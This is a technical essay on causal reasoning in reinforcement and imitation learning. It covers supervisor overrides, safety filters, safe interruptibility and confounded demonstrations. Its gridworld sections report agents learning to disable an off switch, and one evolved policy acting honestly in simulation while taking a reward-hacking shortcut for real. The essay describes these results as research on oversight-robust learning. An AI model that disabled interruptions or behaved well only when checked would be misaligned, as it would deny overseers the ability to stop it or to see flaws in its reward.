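| Objective | Example | Next action in the target | Resulting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | Evolution strategies | None | Best with overrides |
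| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | Highest-valued | Best without overrides |
| Virtual policy value | Virtual Sarsa | Drawn from the learner's policy | Best without overrides |
| Empirical policy value | Empirical Sarsa | The one executed | Allows for later overrides only |

Evolution strategies try out many variants of a policy and keep those that score well. They use only the total reward, so they treat the overrides like any other feature of the task. The equation for Q-learning contains the rewards, the transitions and a maximum over actions, but not P_A, so its solution can't depend on P_A.

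Sarsa has two versions here because "the next action" is ambiguous when a supervisor can replace actions. Virtual Sarsa draws the next action from the learner's own policy, even if the supervisor then executes something else. Empirical Sarsa uses the executed action, and its values are correct for a world with overrides, but it still picks the action with the highest value as if that action were certain to be executed. Langlois and Everitt give a case in which no policy satisfies both of empirical Sarsa's equations, so the algorithm has no policy to converge to.

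The convergence proofs cover learners that keep a separate table entry for each state and action. They also require every action to be *executed* infinitely often in every state, which is a form of positivity. A supervisor who always blocks an action violates this requirement, no matter how often the learner proposes it.

### A short route and a long one

This example, with invented numbers, shows how much depends on the logged field. A robot at a junction can take a long route, which returns 6, or a short one through a corridor. In the corridor it proposes "continue", which returns 8. Each time, a supervisor tosses a coin and on heads replaces "continue" with "halt", which returns 0. Rewards are not discounted.

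Suppose the log stores executed actions. Half of the corridor rows pair "continue" with 8, and the other half pair "halt" with 0. Q-learning therefore values "continue" at 8 and "halt" at 0. It uses the higher value to update the short route's value at the junction, so it takes the short route. Empirical Sarsa updates from the value of whichever action was executed, so it values the short route at 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 0 = 4 and takes the long one.

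Now suppose that the log stores proposed actions, while the algorithm and the world stay the same. Every corridor row then records "continue", and half of them end in 0. Q-learning assigns "continue" a value of 4, and it too takes the long route.

| Method | Value of short route | Choice | Return with halts | Return if halts stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, executed actions | 8 | Short | 4 | 8 |
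| Virtual Sarsa | 8 | Short | 4 | 8 |
| Empirical Sarsa | 4 | Long | 6 | 6 |
| Q-learning, proposed actions | 4 | Long | 6 | 6 |

Both values are right, but they answer different questions:

E[return | do(executed = continue)] = 8

E[return | do(proposed = continue)] = 4

Empirical Sarsa and Q-learning on proposed actions agree here only because the robot has one sensible action in the corridor. Suppose it can also creep through for a return of 7, and the supervisor never halts it while it creeps. Q-learning on proposed actions then values driving at 4 and creeping at 7, so the robot creeps along the short route and earns 7. Empirical Sarsa still ranks driving (8) above creeping (7) inside the corridor, so the robot would propose driving there and face the coin toss. Empirical Sarsa therefore values the corridor at 4, and the robot takes the long route for 6.

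### Learning as if no interruption will come again

Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), had already studied the special case in which a person temporarily replaces the whole policy. Their example is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying one in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, someone has to shut it down and carry it in, so it earns 0. If the robot learns these shutdowns as part of its task, it has more reason to stay indoors, although its owners would prefer that it bring boxes in.

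Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it comes to act as well as if it would never be interrupted again. They propose changing the agent's behaviour during an interruption but not its observations, so that its data records the executed action as if the agent had chosen it. They prove that Q-learning is then safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if it draws the next action in its target from its own uninterrupted policy, a variant that Langlois and Everitt later called Virtual Sarsa.

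The proof requires interruptions to fail occasionally. The probability that a request to interrupt takes effect may rise towards one, but slowly enough that the robot still tries every action in every state infinitely often. Orseau and Armstrong also warn that deleting the interrupted episodes from the training data is likely to introduce its own bias. They leave open whether methods that search directly for a good policy, without action values, could easily be made safely interruptible.

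*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduces test worlds on grids of at most ten by ten cells. In one, an agent earns 50 for reaching a goal and loses 1 per step. The shorter path crosses a cell where, half the time, an interruption holds the agent until the episode ends at 100 steps. A longer path passes a button that disables the interruption. The designers want the agent not to use the button, so a hidden score counts only the reward from uninterrupted episodes.

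They describe Q-learning as safe here only if the interruption overrides the agent's action instead of holding the agent in place. If the agent's data pair "move up" with staying put, Q-learning treats the interruption's effect as an effect of moving up, as it did with the proposed actions in the corridor.

### Why "on-policy" and "off-policy" don't explain the difference

In the tests by Leike and colleagues, Sarsa took changes to its actions into account and Q-learning did not. They attributed this to the standard distinction between on-policy algorithms such as Sarsa, which learn the value of the policy they are following, and off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning, which can learn about the best policy while following another.

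Langlois and Everitt reject this explanation because it does not group the four cases correctly. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy, since it draws its next action from its current policy, yet it learns the same policy as Q-learning. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies are also on-policy, but the policies they learn differ from Virtual Sarsa's and from each other. The result depends on the equation the algorithm is meant to satisfy, and in particular on whether that equation includes the overrides.

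They checked this on slightly simplified versions of two of the gridworlds. One was the world with the off switch. In the other, drinking a bottle of whisky on the way to the goal earns a small reward but makes many later actions random, which an agent should take into account.

| Algorithm | Disables off switch | Drinks whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
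| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

Every algorithm got one world right and the other wrong, because each allows for changed actions either in both worlds or in neither. Langlois and Everitt point out that the designer can avoid this by choosing which action to log for each kind of change. If the log records the action the agent chose before the whisky scrambled it, the scrambling becomes part of how the world works, and Q-learning would then learn to avoid the bottle. This works only if the change depends on what the policy does in the present state, so it can't represent a supervisor who judges the policy as a whole.

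In their third test, a supervisor can replace the agent's action. The agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or for real, and a flaw in the reward means that an unwanted shortcut scores higher than doing the task as intended (1 against 0 in simulation, 3 against 2 for real). Before the agent acts for real, the supervisor simulates its policy. If the policy would take the shortcut in simulation, she replaces the agent's real action with "abort", which has a reward of −3. The environment also swaps the agent's choice between simulation and real 10% of the time.

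In all 100 runs, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose real work, proposed the shortcut and were overridden, for an average return of about −2.6, calculated from the stated rewards. Empirical Sarsa accounted for the override and chose simulation, where it took the shortcut for an average return of about 0.6. An agent that was always honest in real work would have had a return of about 1.8. Evolution strategies produced a policy that was honest in simulation and took the shortcut in real work, for a return of about 2.7.

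Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably the most desirable of the four despite their low reward, because the supervisor can tell from their blocked attempts that the reward is flawed. This is a good argument for leaving overrides out of the learned values, but it comes from a world with three states, and large neural networks don't satisfy the assumptions of the proofs.

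### Which action should a safety filter's log keep?

Safety filters, like the one that kept a robot away from a wall, automatically override unsafe actions that the agent proposes. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes four ways to train on the resulting data. The learner can use the proposed action, the proposed action with a penalty for triggering the filter, the executed action, or two separate examples, one with the penalised proposal and one with the executed action.

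One survey tabulates 17 earlier general-purpose methods that replace an unsafe action or move it to the nearest safe one. Of these, eleven trained the agent on the action it proposed, six of those with a penalty, and only two trained it on the action that was executed. In the survey's own experiments with a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, adding a penalty improved training.

Recent advice about which action to use for training looks contradictory. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the critic, the network that estimates action values, should train on the executed action, because otherwise it credits outcomes to actions that were never executed. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) says on-policy algorithms must store the proposed action, while off-policy algorithms can store either. An on-policy algorithm adjusts how likely its policy is to choose the stored action, and the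 policy chose only the proposed one.

The warning about miscredited outcomes is too strong as a general rule. A value of 4 for proposing "continue" is accurate as long as the filter stays on, but it would be a mistake to read it as the value of actually continuing.

*Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids the ambiguity by storing both the proposed and the executed action. It trains the critic on the executed action and filters the next proposed action when computing the target. Filtering the next action matters as much as training on the executed one, because without it, the short route's value in the corridor would leave out the halts.

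*FAITH* (2026), a method tested on simulated humanoids among other systems, trains its task policy separately from its safety critic. The policy learns from the probabilities of its own proposed actions and the returns they earned after filtering, so it adapts to the filter. The safety critic learns from stored experience. The policy and filter are deployed together.

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. They studied filters that move an unsafe action to the nearest safe one. They treated the filter either as part of the environment, learning the values of proposed actions, or as part of the policy, learning the values of executed actions. They prove that both approaches have the same optimal values. For algorithms that learn only the value of each state, such as A2C, every training update is also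 identical.

The arrangements differ for algorithms that improve a policy by following the slope of its action values. Suppose a filter caps a robot's speed at 5. Proposals of 6 and 20 both become 5 and earn the same reward, so the value of a proposal is flat above the cap, and following its slope doesn't lower the proposed speed. The values of executed speeds have no such flat stretch, but the policy update also depends on how much changing the proposal changes the executed speed, which is zero above the cap. Markgraf and colleagues argue that this zero does more harm than the flat stretch, since a learned value function is never perfectly flat.

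Their results with TD3, an algorithm of this kind, mostly agree. The table gives average returns in four simulated tasks, where less negative is better. The corrected versions penalise the gap between the proposed and executed actions, and each figure is the best result from several settings.

| Task | Proposed | Executed | Proposed, corrected | Executed, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −10.5 | −13.2 | −7.5 |
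| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −66.3 | −42.8 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −51.3 | −32.7 | −26.1 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −26.5 | −18.7 | −12.6 |

Without corrections, training on proposed actions did better in three of the four tasks. With corrections, training on executed actions did better in three tasks and slightly worse in the fourth, but took roughly 4 to 13 times as long to compute. Returns varied widely between runs, and choosing the best setting makes the corrected results look better than they should. The two methods also differ in more than which action is logged, because training on executed actions passes the training signal through the filter.

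A penalty can train the policy to trigger the filter less often. In the quadrotor task, the strongest penalty cut the average number of interventions from 194 to 46 and improved the return. In the navigation task, where the best path runs close to obstacles, the same penalty worsened the return from −34.2 to −48.1, and interventions rose from 84 to 97.

### When the learned values should leave overrides out

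If the filter will remain in place, the learner should account for it. *Safety Filtering While Training* says that a policy may come to depend on its filter, but that this is not a problem as long as the filter stays on. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training under a filter does not lower the performance the policy eventually reaches, if the filter is permissive enough. One of the filters it tested allowed no safety violations in either of two tasks, across five repetitions.

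Some lasting interruptions call for preparation. Orseau and Armstrong mention a robot that someone switches off at two o'clock every night, and they suggest this case may need a completely different solution. The robot shouldn't resist, but it should first finish carrying its load or secure it. A learner that expects never to be interrupted would have no reason to do so.

If the overrides will end when training does, values learned from executed actions seem to be the right choice, provided the overrides are random. When a coin decides the halts, the robot in the corridor earns 8 once they stop, and the more cautious learners earn only 6. Suppose instead that the supervisor halts the robot exactly when a worker the robot can't see is in the corridor, and that driving on would injure the worker, for a return of −10. The log looks the same. "Continue" returns 8 every time it is executed, because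 the supervisor allows it only when the corridor is clear. Q-learning again takes the short route, but without the supervisor, that route returns 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × (−10) = −1 on average.

The worker is a confounder. The models above exclude this case because they make overrides depend only on the recorded state and the policy. The case is plausible, since Leike and colleagues explain the interruptions in their off-switch world as preventing collisions with warehouse workers, whom the grid doesn't show. Their program decides whether to interrupt by a coin toss, so the agent loses nothing by ignoring the reason for an interruption. A real supervisor's interruptions would carry information about the workers.

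The value of proposing "continue" is still 4 in this case, which is correct while she is watching. As with adding age to the physician's log, logging the worker's presence would not be enough to correct the 8, because the robot never drove on with a worker there. Someone would have to add the −10 from a simulator or from what they already know about collisions.

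## Demonstrations shaped by causes that were not recorded

The log used to train the clone that copied the brake light included everything the driver reacted to, but many logs lack one of the causes of the recorded actions. Sometimes the demonstrator saw something that wasn't recorded, as when a driver moves off because another driver waves her on and the car's camera doesn't capture the wave. Sometimes nobody saw the cause, as when a gust tilts a quadcopter and the log stores the resulting movement as if the pilot had chosen it.

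*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) gives an example with both kinds of hidden cause. Airline staff set profit margins using what they know about seasons and events. Operating costs that they don't know at the time also affect the final price, and the log omits both the seasons and the costs. A good imitator would respond to the seasons as the staff do, without reproducing the random price changes caused by costs.

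### Two errors that more data won't correct

*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2020) describes drones that film highway traffic. The recordings show each car's position and speed, but not the tail light of the car ahead, which the driver behind it uses. In a simplified version, the traffic, the light and the driver's action are each 0 or 1. The light matches the traffic at random, half the time. The right action is 1 if the light and the traffic match and 0 if they differ.

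The driver sees both and always scores 1. In the log, however, she chooses each action half the time, whatever the traffic is like. A clone therefore learns to choose at random with equal probability and scores 0.5 on average, even if the log is infinitely long. No other rule based on traffic alone would do better.

The earlier car, whose driver steers by −0.5 times its offset from the lane centre, illustrates the second kind of hidden cause. Each push on the car lasts two steps. Suppose wind now causes the pushes, and the log contains only the offset and the executed steering. Ordinary regression still gives a gain of −0.25, because each gust affects both the offset and the steering. A longer log only narrows the uncertainty around that figure.

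Giving the clone a history of past offsets doesn't solve this. Past offsets carry information about the present gust, so the clone learns to predict the driver's steering plus part of the gust. When the clone drives, it adds that predicted part to the real gust. The clone could in principle avoid this error, because the driver's rule uses only the offset, which the clone also has.

### A graph test for safe copying

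Zhang and colleagues worked out when copying is safe despite a hidden cause. Their test uses a causal graph, in which an arrow from one variable to another means the first directly affects the second. The analyst picks some recorded variables for the learner to use, deletes every arrow that leaves the action, and checks whether those variables block every remaining path between the action and the outcome. Using a variable blocks a path that runs through it, unless the arrows on either side of it both point to it.

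These two graphs differ by a single arrow:

| | Tail light matters to the outcome | Tail light affects only the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Causes of the action | Traffic, light | Traffic, light |
| Causes of the outcome | Traffic, light, action | Traffic, action |
| Path left open if the learner uses traffic | Action ← light → outcome | None |
| Can a clone match the driver? | Not in general | Yes |

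In the right-hand graph, the light might make the driver brake without affecting whether braking was a good idea. In that case, a clone that brakes equally often in the same traffic will do as well on average as she does.

Zhang and colleagues call this test the π-backdoor criterion. They prove that if some set of recorded variables passes, a clone using exactly that set will have the same distribution of outcomes as the expert. If no set passes, no policy computed from the log can match the expert in every environment that fits the graph. The test works even if the log contains no outcomes, as is common in imitation learning.

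It also shows how an extra input can do harm. In another version of the highway example, the tail light doesn't affect the outcome directly, and the log also records when a car in the left lane brakes. That car responds to both the tail light and the weather, and the weather also affects the outcome. If the left car brakes while the tail light is off, the weather is probably bad. Using the left car's braking as an input therefore creates a link between the tail light and the weather, and so between the driver's action and the outcome.

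Zhang and colleagues measured the distance between the clone's and the driver's distributions of outcomes, where 0 means that they are identical. The distance was 0.0018 for a clone that ignored the left car and 0.2937 for one that used it.

The analyst must know the graph in advance, either from knowledge of driving or from another experiment. The analyst can't use the drone's log to distinguish the two graphs in the table, because the log contains neither the light nor the outcome.

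### Matching results instead of actions

Even if a graph fails the test, the probabilities in a particular log may allow a learner to match the expert. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a hidden cause affects both the action and the outcome, but the action affects the outcome only through a recorded intermediate step. The learner can estimate how the action changes the step and, among occasions with the same action, how the step changes the outcome. Front-door adjustment combines these two estimates to give the effect of the action on the outcome.

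In the example, the expert gets the good outcome 82% of the time. A learner can match this by always choosing action 0, which differs from what the expert does. A clone that merely copied how often the expert took each action would get about 70%, by the same formula.

If the log doesn't record outcomes, the learner can use a surrogate, a recorded variable through which the action has all of its influence on the outcome. The learner looks for a policy that gives the surrogate the same distribution as in the demonstrations. Finding one also requires the causal graph, and sometimes no such policy exists.

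When the graph and the log are consistent with several answers, the learner can still use bounds. In the example of the door with two buttons, a cautious learner would always press A, because A's lower bound is higher than B's. According to Shao and colleagues, a 2024 paper by Ruan and colleagues develops cautious imitation methods for cases like this. However, the guaranteed result can be well below what the expert achieves, as it is in the door example.

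### Tasks with many steps

In a longer task, a hidden cause may influence some actions and not others, and later actions may undo earlier ones. Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim extended the graph test to such tasks in 2021, and *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) restates the extended test. The analyst chooses a set of recorded inputs for each action and redraws the graph so that all later actions depend only on the inputs chosen for them.

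Each action must then meet one of two conditions. Either its inputs block every path to the outcome other than the action's own effect, as before, or the action has no effect on the outcome once the imitator controls the later actions. For example, if only the final position of a robot's arm matters, and the imitator's last command sets that position whatever came before, the imitator doesn't need to copy the earlier commands correctly.

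Checking thousands of steps this way is slow, and the sets of inputs grow with the task. Tagor and colleagues solve the problem exactly for a short window and reuse the answer throughout the task. Reusing the answer is correct if hidden and recorded influences reach back no further than the window and the same graph applies at every step.

The tests used simulated robots in mazes. In the first set of tasks, a four-legged "ant" has to reach a goal in wind. The expert sees which way the ant is facing, while the imitator has only a compass that the wind disturbs. The compass reading therefore has two causes, the ant's direction and the wind, like the left car's braking, and the graph test excludes it. A second set of tasks uses a humanoid robot, ground tremors and a vibration sensor. The table gives success rates.

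| Task | Expert | Causal cloning | Causal SQIL | Causal IQ-Learn | Best method using the misleading sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium maze | 87.6% | 77.9% | 90.7% | 84.3% | 0% |
| Ant, large maze | 55.9% | 39.8% | 45.0% | 58.9% | 0% |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 33.8% | 10.4% | 24.7% | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Humanoid, large maze | 7.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 3.0% | 5.0% |

Causal SQIL gives the learner a reward of 1 for the expert's steps and 0 for its own. Causal IQ-Learn estimates action values that would explain the expert's choices. Both let the learner practise in the environment, which helps it recover from mistakes that a behavior-cloned policy can't correct. The differences in the last row are too small to mean much.

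These results depend on a change in the wind or tremors between training and testing. When conditions stayed the same, the methods that used the misleading sensor scored about as well as the others, and sometimes better, so ordinary evaluation would not have revealed the problem. The theory's guarantee also doesn't cover these tests, because hiding the ant's orientation violates the condition for matching the expert exactly. Leaving out the compass removes one source of error but doesn't restore the missing information.

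### Inferring a hidden fact from history

If a hidden fact stays the same, the learner may be able to work it out. Suppose a truck driver knows whether her trailer is loaded and brakes early if it is. A learner that doesn't know the load can brake lightly once and see how quickly the truck slows down. From then on, it can brake much as she would.

The learner has to infer the load from how the truck responds. The driver's early braking is also evidence of a heavy load, but the learner's own early braking is not. *Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Vuorio et al., 2022) addresses this problem for hidden facts that stay fixed throughout an episode. Shao and colleagues describe this line of work as learning the effect of setting an action from outside, and as needing either a simulator or an expert who answers questions during training.

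The designer must know that the hidden fact lasts long enough to be useful and that the history contains evidence of it. The designer can partly check this by querying the expert. If the learner still disagrees with the expert late in an episode, either the fact has changed or the history contains too little information about it. This check isn't possible with a fixed log, and the method can't help with the first decision in an episode because there is no history yet.

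### An earlier state as an instrument

With gusts, history can instead supply an instrument, which the learner uses to remove the hidden cause's effect from the data. For the car in the wind, an instrument must be related to the present offset, be unrelated to the present gust, and affect the steering only through the present offset.

In the lane example, the previous offset meets all three conditions. The gain is now a ratio of two covariances with the previous offset:

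gain = Cov(u(t), x(t−1)) / Cov(x(t), x(t−1))

The present offset is half the previous one plus the previous push. The offset has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1 with a push at the same step, so the denominator is 0.5 × 4 + 1 = 3.

For the numerator, the executed steering is −0.5 x(t) + d(t). The first part contributes −0.5 × 3 = −1.5. The push d(t) consists of e(t) and e(t−1), whereas the previous offset depends only on e(t−2) and earlier terms, so the second part contributes nothing. The result is

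−1.5 / 3 = −0.5

which is the driver's true gain. The learner has recovered her rule without ever observing the wind.

Swamy and colleagues introduced this use of past states in *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (2022). Their model has the same structure as the lane example, with each hidden disturbance affecting two consecutive actions, but it also allows nonlinear driving rules. Zeng, Nie and colleagues describe the two algorithms from Swamy's paper in *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* (2025).

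One of these, DoubIL, needs a simulator. It starts from the previous recorded state and simulates a new present state, which the actual gust didn't affect. It then fits the policy to these simulated states and the recorded actions. The other, ResiduIL, needs only the log and sets up a contest between two networks:

minimise over π, maximise over f: average of 2(a − π(s)) f(z) − f(z)²

Here a is the recorded action, s the present state and z the previous state. The network f is trained to predict the policy's errors from z, and the policy π is adjusted until f can't predict them. In the lane example, f could predict the errors left by a gain of −0.25, which have a covariance of −0.75 with the previous offset, but not those left by a gain of −0.5.

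### Gusts that outlast the lag

This works only if the disturbance is over by the time the instrument's lag has passed. Suppose each gust lasts three steps, so that d(t) = e(t) + e(t−1) + e(t−2). The gust e(t−2) has already changed the previous offset and is still pushing the car, so the previous offset is no longer a valid instrument, but the offset two steps back still is.

The next table shows the gain each method would estimate with unlimited data. The driver's true gain is −0.5 in every row. In the last row, a gust loses a fifth of its remaining strength at each step, so it never fully ends.

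| Duration of gusts | Ordinary regression | Previous offset | Offset two steps back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps | −0.25 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Three steps | −0.16 | −0.34 | −0.5 |
| Fading by a fifth per step | −0.07 | −0.13 | −0.16 |

A learner could compare the estimates from different lags. If they disagree, at least one instrument is invalid, as in the second row. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the instruments are valid. With the fading gusts, for example, lags of four and five steps both give the same wrong estimate of about −0.19.

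In fact, no test could recover the true gain from that last log. Take a different driver who removes only a fifth of the offset per step, in gusts that lose half their strength per step. Both cars follow exactly the same equation:

x(t+1) = 1.3 x(t) − 0.4 x(t−1) + e(t)

With the same starting offsets and random terms, the two logs would be identical to the last digit. Telling the two cases apart requires some knowledge of the wind or the driver. Knowing that every gust ends within a certain number of steps would be enough.

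Choosing a very long lag to be safe can produce a weak instrument, one that is only slightly correlated with the present offset. In the first row, the correlation is 0.75 when the instrument is the previous offset, and it halves with each further step back. With a lag of five steps it is below 0.05, so the learner would need an enormous log to get a precise answer.

The driver must also respond only to the present offset. If she watches how fast the car is drifting, the previous offset affects her steering directly and is no longer a valid instrument, however short the gusts are. Adding the drift speed to the recorded state would help, but the learner would then need enough earlier readings to serve as instruments for both the offset and the drift speed.

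### One condition for both hidden causes

Shao and colleagues combine the two problems. They write each recorded action as

action = expert's rule(state, what only the expert saw) + noise

The learner can't reproduce the expert's rule exactly because it lacks one of the inputs. Instead, it aims for the expert's average action given the history of states and actions so far. In the airline example, the history helps it infer seasonal demand. But the history is also affected by the noise, so a clone trained on it would learn the wrong policy.

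Suppose that noise k steps apart is independent. The part of the history that ended k steps ago then can't predict the present noise, whose average is zero. This leads to a condition on the policy π:

E[action − π(history) | history up to k steps ago] = 0

In words, the policy's errors must average to zero whatever happened up to k steps ago. Econometricians call this a conditional moment restriction. The history up to that point serves as the instrument, as the previous offset did in the lane example.

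Shao and colleagues' algorithm, DML-IL, first trains a model to generate the next k steps from an old history, then trains the policy on these generated continuations. The recorded continuations are unsuitable because the noise that disturbed the present action also shaped the states leading up to it.

Over T steps, the expert's expected reward exceeds the learner's by at most

T² × (c × ε × ν + 2δ)

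where ε measures how far the policy is from satisfying the condition, and ν grows as the instrument gets weaker. The constant c depends on the distribution of the noise, and δ measures how much the history leaves unknown about what the expert saw. So even a perfect solution to the condition leaves a gap if the history says little about the seasons.

However, the condition alone doesn't determine the policy if the policy can also use the old history as an input. In the lane example, steering by −0.375 times the previous offset also satisfies the condition, because that is the best prediction of the steering from the previous offset, yet this policy ignores where the car is now. The bound gives no guarantee here, since ν would be infinite for any set of policies that included such a rule. The designer therefore has to restrict the set of policies as well.

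In simulated tests, DML-IL learned from 40 demonstrations of 500 steps each, on ticket pricing and on three virtual bodies that had to run at a changing speed known only to the expert. It earned more reward than ResiduIL, which removes the noise but doesn't use history to infer what the expert saw. In ticket pricing, policies trained by ordinary behavioral cloning did little better than random ones, with or without a history.

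The advantage over ResiduIL shrank as the noise lasted longer. In ticket pricing, it almost vanished when the noise lasted 20 steps, because history that old contained little information about current demand.

Shao and colleagues also tested what happens if the designer underestimates how long the noise lasts. The true value of k was 10. A score of 1 equals the expert's reward without noise.

| Assumed k | Half Cheetah (running robot) | Ticket pricing |
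|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

Small errors did little harm to the running robot's score, but the score halved between 6 and 5. The score for ticket pricing declined more steadily. These results don't establish a safe margin for a new task.

The designer must know an upper limit on k and must know that the noise simply adds to the expert's action. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that data generally can't verify k, although indirect tests can cast doubt on a particular choice. They consider additive noise plausible for wind acting on a drone, but not for much of healthcare.

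### Choosing the lag from the data

Zeng and colleagues try to find the right lag automatically. To show why the lag matters, they first run Swamy and colleagues' algorithms on noise that affects three consecutive actions instead of two, and find that performance drops substantially.

Their method takes a past state as a candidate instrument and uses it to fit a rule for the expert's actions. It then tests whether the rule's errors are statistically independent of the candidate. If they aren't, it rejects the candidate and tries the state one step earlier.

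The method relies on independence being a stronger requirement than a lack of correlation. Fitting a straight-line rule with an instrument always makes the rule's errors uncorrelated with that instrument, even if the instrument is invalid. In the lane example with three-step gusts, the errors of the wrong gain, −0.34, are uncorrelated with the previous offset. If all the disturbances follow a normal distribution, these errors are also independent of the previous offset, so the method fails to detect that the instrument is invalid.

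Zeng and colleagues prove that their test can't work for linear systems in which all the noise is normally distributed. It works for linear systems if some of the relevant noise has another distribution, because the shared disturbance then leaves a pattern that correlation doesn't measure. For nonlinear systems, they need a further technical condition on how the errors and the candidate vary together.

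They tested the method on three simulated control tasks with noise lasting from three to seven steps. With enough demonstrations, it chose a valid instrument more than 80% of the time for every noise distribution they tried, and around 90% of the time in two of the tasks. Policies trained with the chosen instrument imitated the expert better than ordinary clones or policies trained with Swamy and colleagues' methods.

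Their policies also did better when there was no confounding, particularly with few demonstrations. Ordinary cloning should be sound in that setting, so some of the advantage probably comes from something other than removing confounding.

The method doesn't require the exact lag, only knowledge that the noise ends within the range of lags tested and isn't of a kind that defeats the test. It can still fail on a short log, because it accepts the first candidate it can't reject, and a small sample may be too noisy to reject an invalid one. It also can't resolve the case of the fading gusts, because no analysis can separate two drivers whose logs are identical.

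### Noisy measurements as proxies

Sometimes the log contains an imperfect measurement of the hidden cause. For example, a car may not measure how slippery the road is but may have a sensor that detects when a wheel slips. One solution is to give the clone this measurement as another input. This works as long as the sensor behaves the same way in use as in training. It can fail if the car gets a new sensor with different errors.

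Bo and Ghassami (2026), in *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*, use the noisy measurement of the hidden cause only during training. Their method, CausIL, looks for the action the expert would take most often if someone set the present state from outside, so that it carried no information about the hidden cause. The method needs two proxies, variables that each reflect the hidden cause imperfectly, and uses the noisy measurement and the previous state.

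An example with invented numbers shows how two proxies can be enough. Roads are icy 60% of the time. At high speed, the expert brakes only if the road is icy. She rarely drives fast on ice, so most of the high-speed examples come from dry roads, and a clone given only the speed learns not to brake. This is dangerous because the clone can't detect ice and is just as likely to drive fast on it as on dry roads.

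The slip sensor gives a warning on 90% of icy steps and 20% of dry ones, but the learner doesn't know these rates. It sees only this for steps at high speed:

| Speed one step earlier | Slip warnings | Expert brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 27% | 10% |
| Slow | 48% | 40% |

An increase of 21 points in warnings goes with an increase of 30 points in braking. Over the whole log, at all speeds, the sensor gives a warning on 62% of steps. Extending the line to that rate gives

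10 + (62 − 27) × 30/21 = 60

If somebody set the speed to high regardless of the road, the expert would brake 60% of the time, which matches the share of icy roads, so the learner should brake. Bo and Ghassami do the same calculation with matrices when there are more than two categories, and extend it to continuous measurements.

The designer has to know that three assumptions hold. The sensor's errors must not depend on the car's speed once the road condition is fixed. The previous speed may influence braking only through the present speed and the road. The expert must sometimes drive at each speed on each kind of road, which is positivity again. The designer can't confirm these assumptions from the data, because they all involve the unrecorded state of the road.

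The designer can use the log to help check whether the proxies are informative enough. If both rows of the table had the same rate of warnings, there would be no line to extend. But how much variation the method needs depends on the number of hidden road conditions, which the designer must assume.

Even when the method works, its policy isn't always the best one. The policy ignores the slip sensor while driving, so it loses useful information if the sensor is stable. It also assumes that the hidden cause is as common in deployment as in training. A learner trained on roads that are icy 60% of the time would brake too readily somewhere warm.

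Bo and Ghassami tested CausIL on real hourly records from intensive care. The state consisted of five vital signs, and the hidden cause was the patient's lactate level, which indicates how severe the illness is. The records didn't include the doctors' actions, so a program generated them, selecting one of three treatment levels based on the vital signs and the previous lactate level. The learner received a noisy version of that lactate level.

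When the noise changed between training and testing, the clone that used the noisy measurement got much worse, while CausIL remained stable. CausIL also made fewer errors than the clones on a test group with longer stays and higher lactate. The theory doesn't guarantee this result, because the hidden cause had become more common. Since the program's actions followed the assumed structure by design, the test can't show whether real doctors' decisions follow it.

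## Sequence models that treat their own actions as evidence

An imitator that lacks something the expert knew has to guess, and it can then mistake its own guess for information. The learner in the truck could do this with its own early braking. Sequence models are prone to this mistake because they learn to predict each item in a sequence from all the items before it.

Language models are the best-known sequence models, but the same technique works on records of actions and observations. Trained on many logs of experts at work, the model estimates

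P(next action | past actions, past observations)

A program uses the model as a policy by drawing an action from its predicted distribution, executing it, adding the action and its result to the record, and running the model again. The record doesn't show that the model is now choosing the actions, whereas the expert chose all of them in the training logs. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call the resulting errors self-delusions in *Shaking the foundations*.

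### A prize, a frog and two boxes

Their smallest example has two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The log records which box she opened and what was inside, but not what she knew.

Write θ for the box with the prize, a for the box opened and o for its contents. A model trained on this log correctly predicts that the expert will open each box half the time and always find the prize. Suppose the model now has to play. It picks box 1 at random, and the pick goes into the record. Bayes' rule then gives

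P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

because the expert would always open box 1 if the prize were there and never otherwise. The model therefore predicts the prize with certainty, as it would have done after picking box 2. In fact, it will find the prize half the time.

The model's pick did not depend on θ, so the correct calculation treats it as an intervention:

P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = P(θ = 1) = ½

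The probability of finding the prize is then also ½. Once the box is open, its contents provide evidence too, and the two posteriors are

P(θ | a, o) = P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a) / Σ over θ′ of P(θ′) × P(a | θ′) × P(o | θ′, a)

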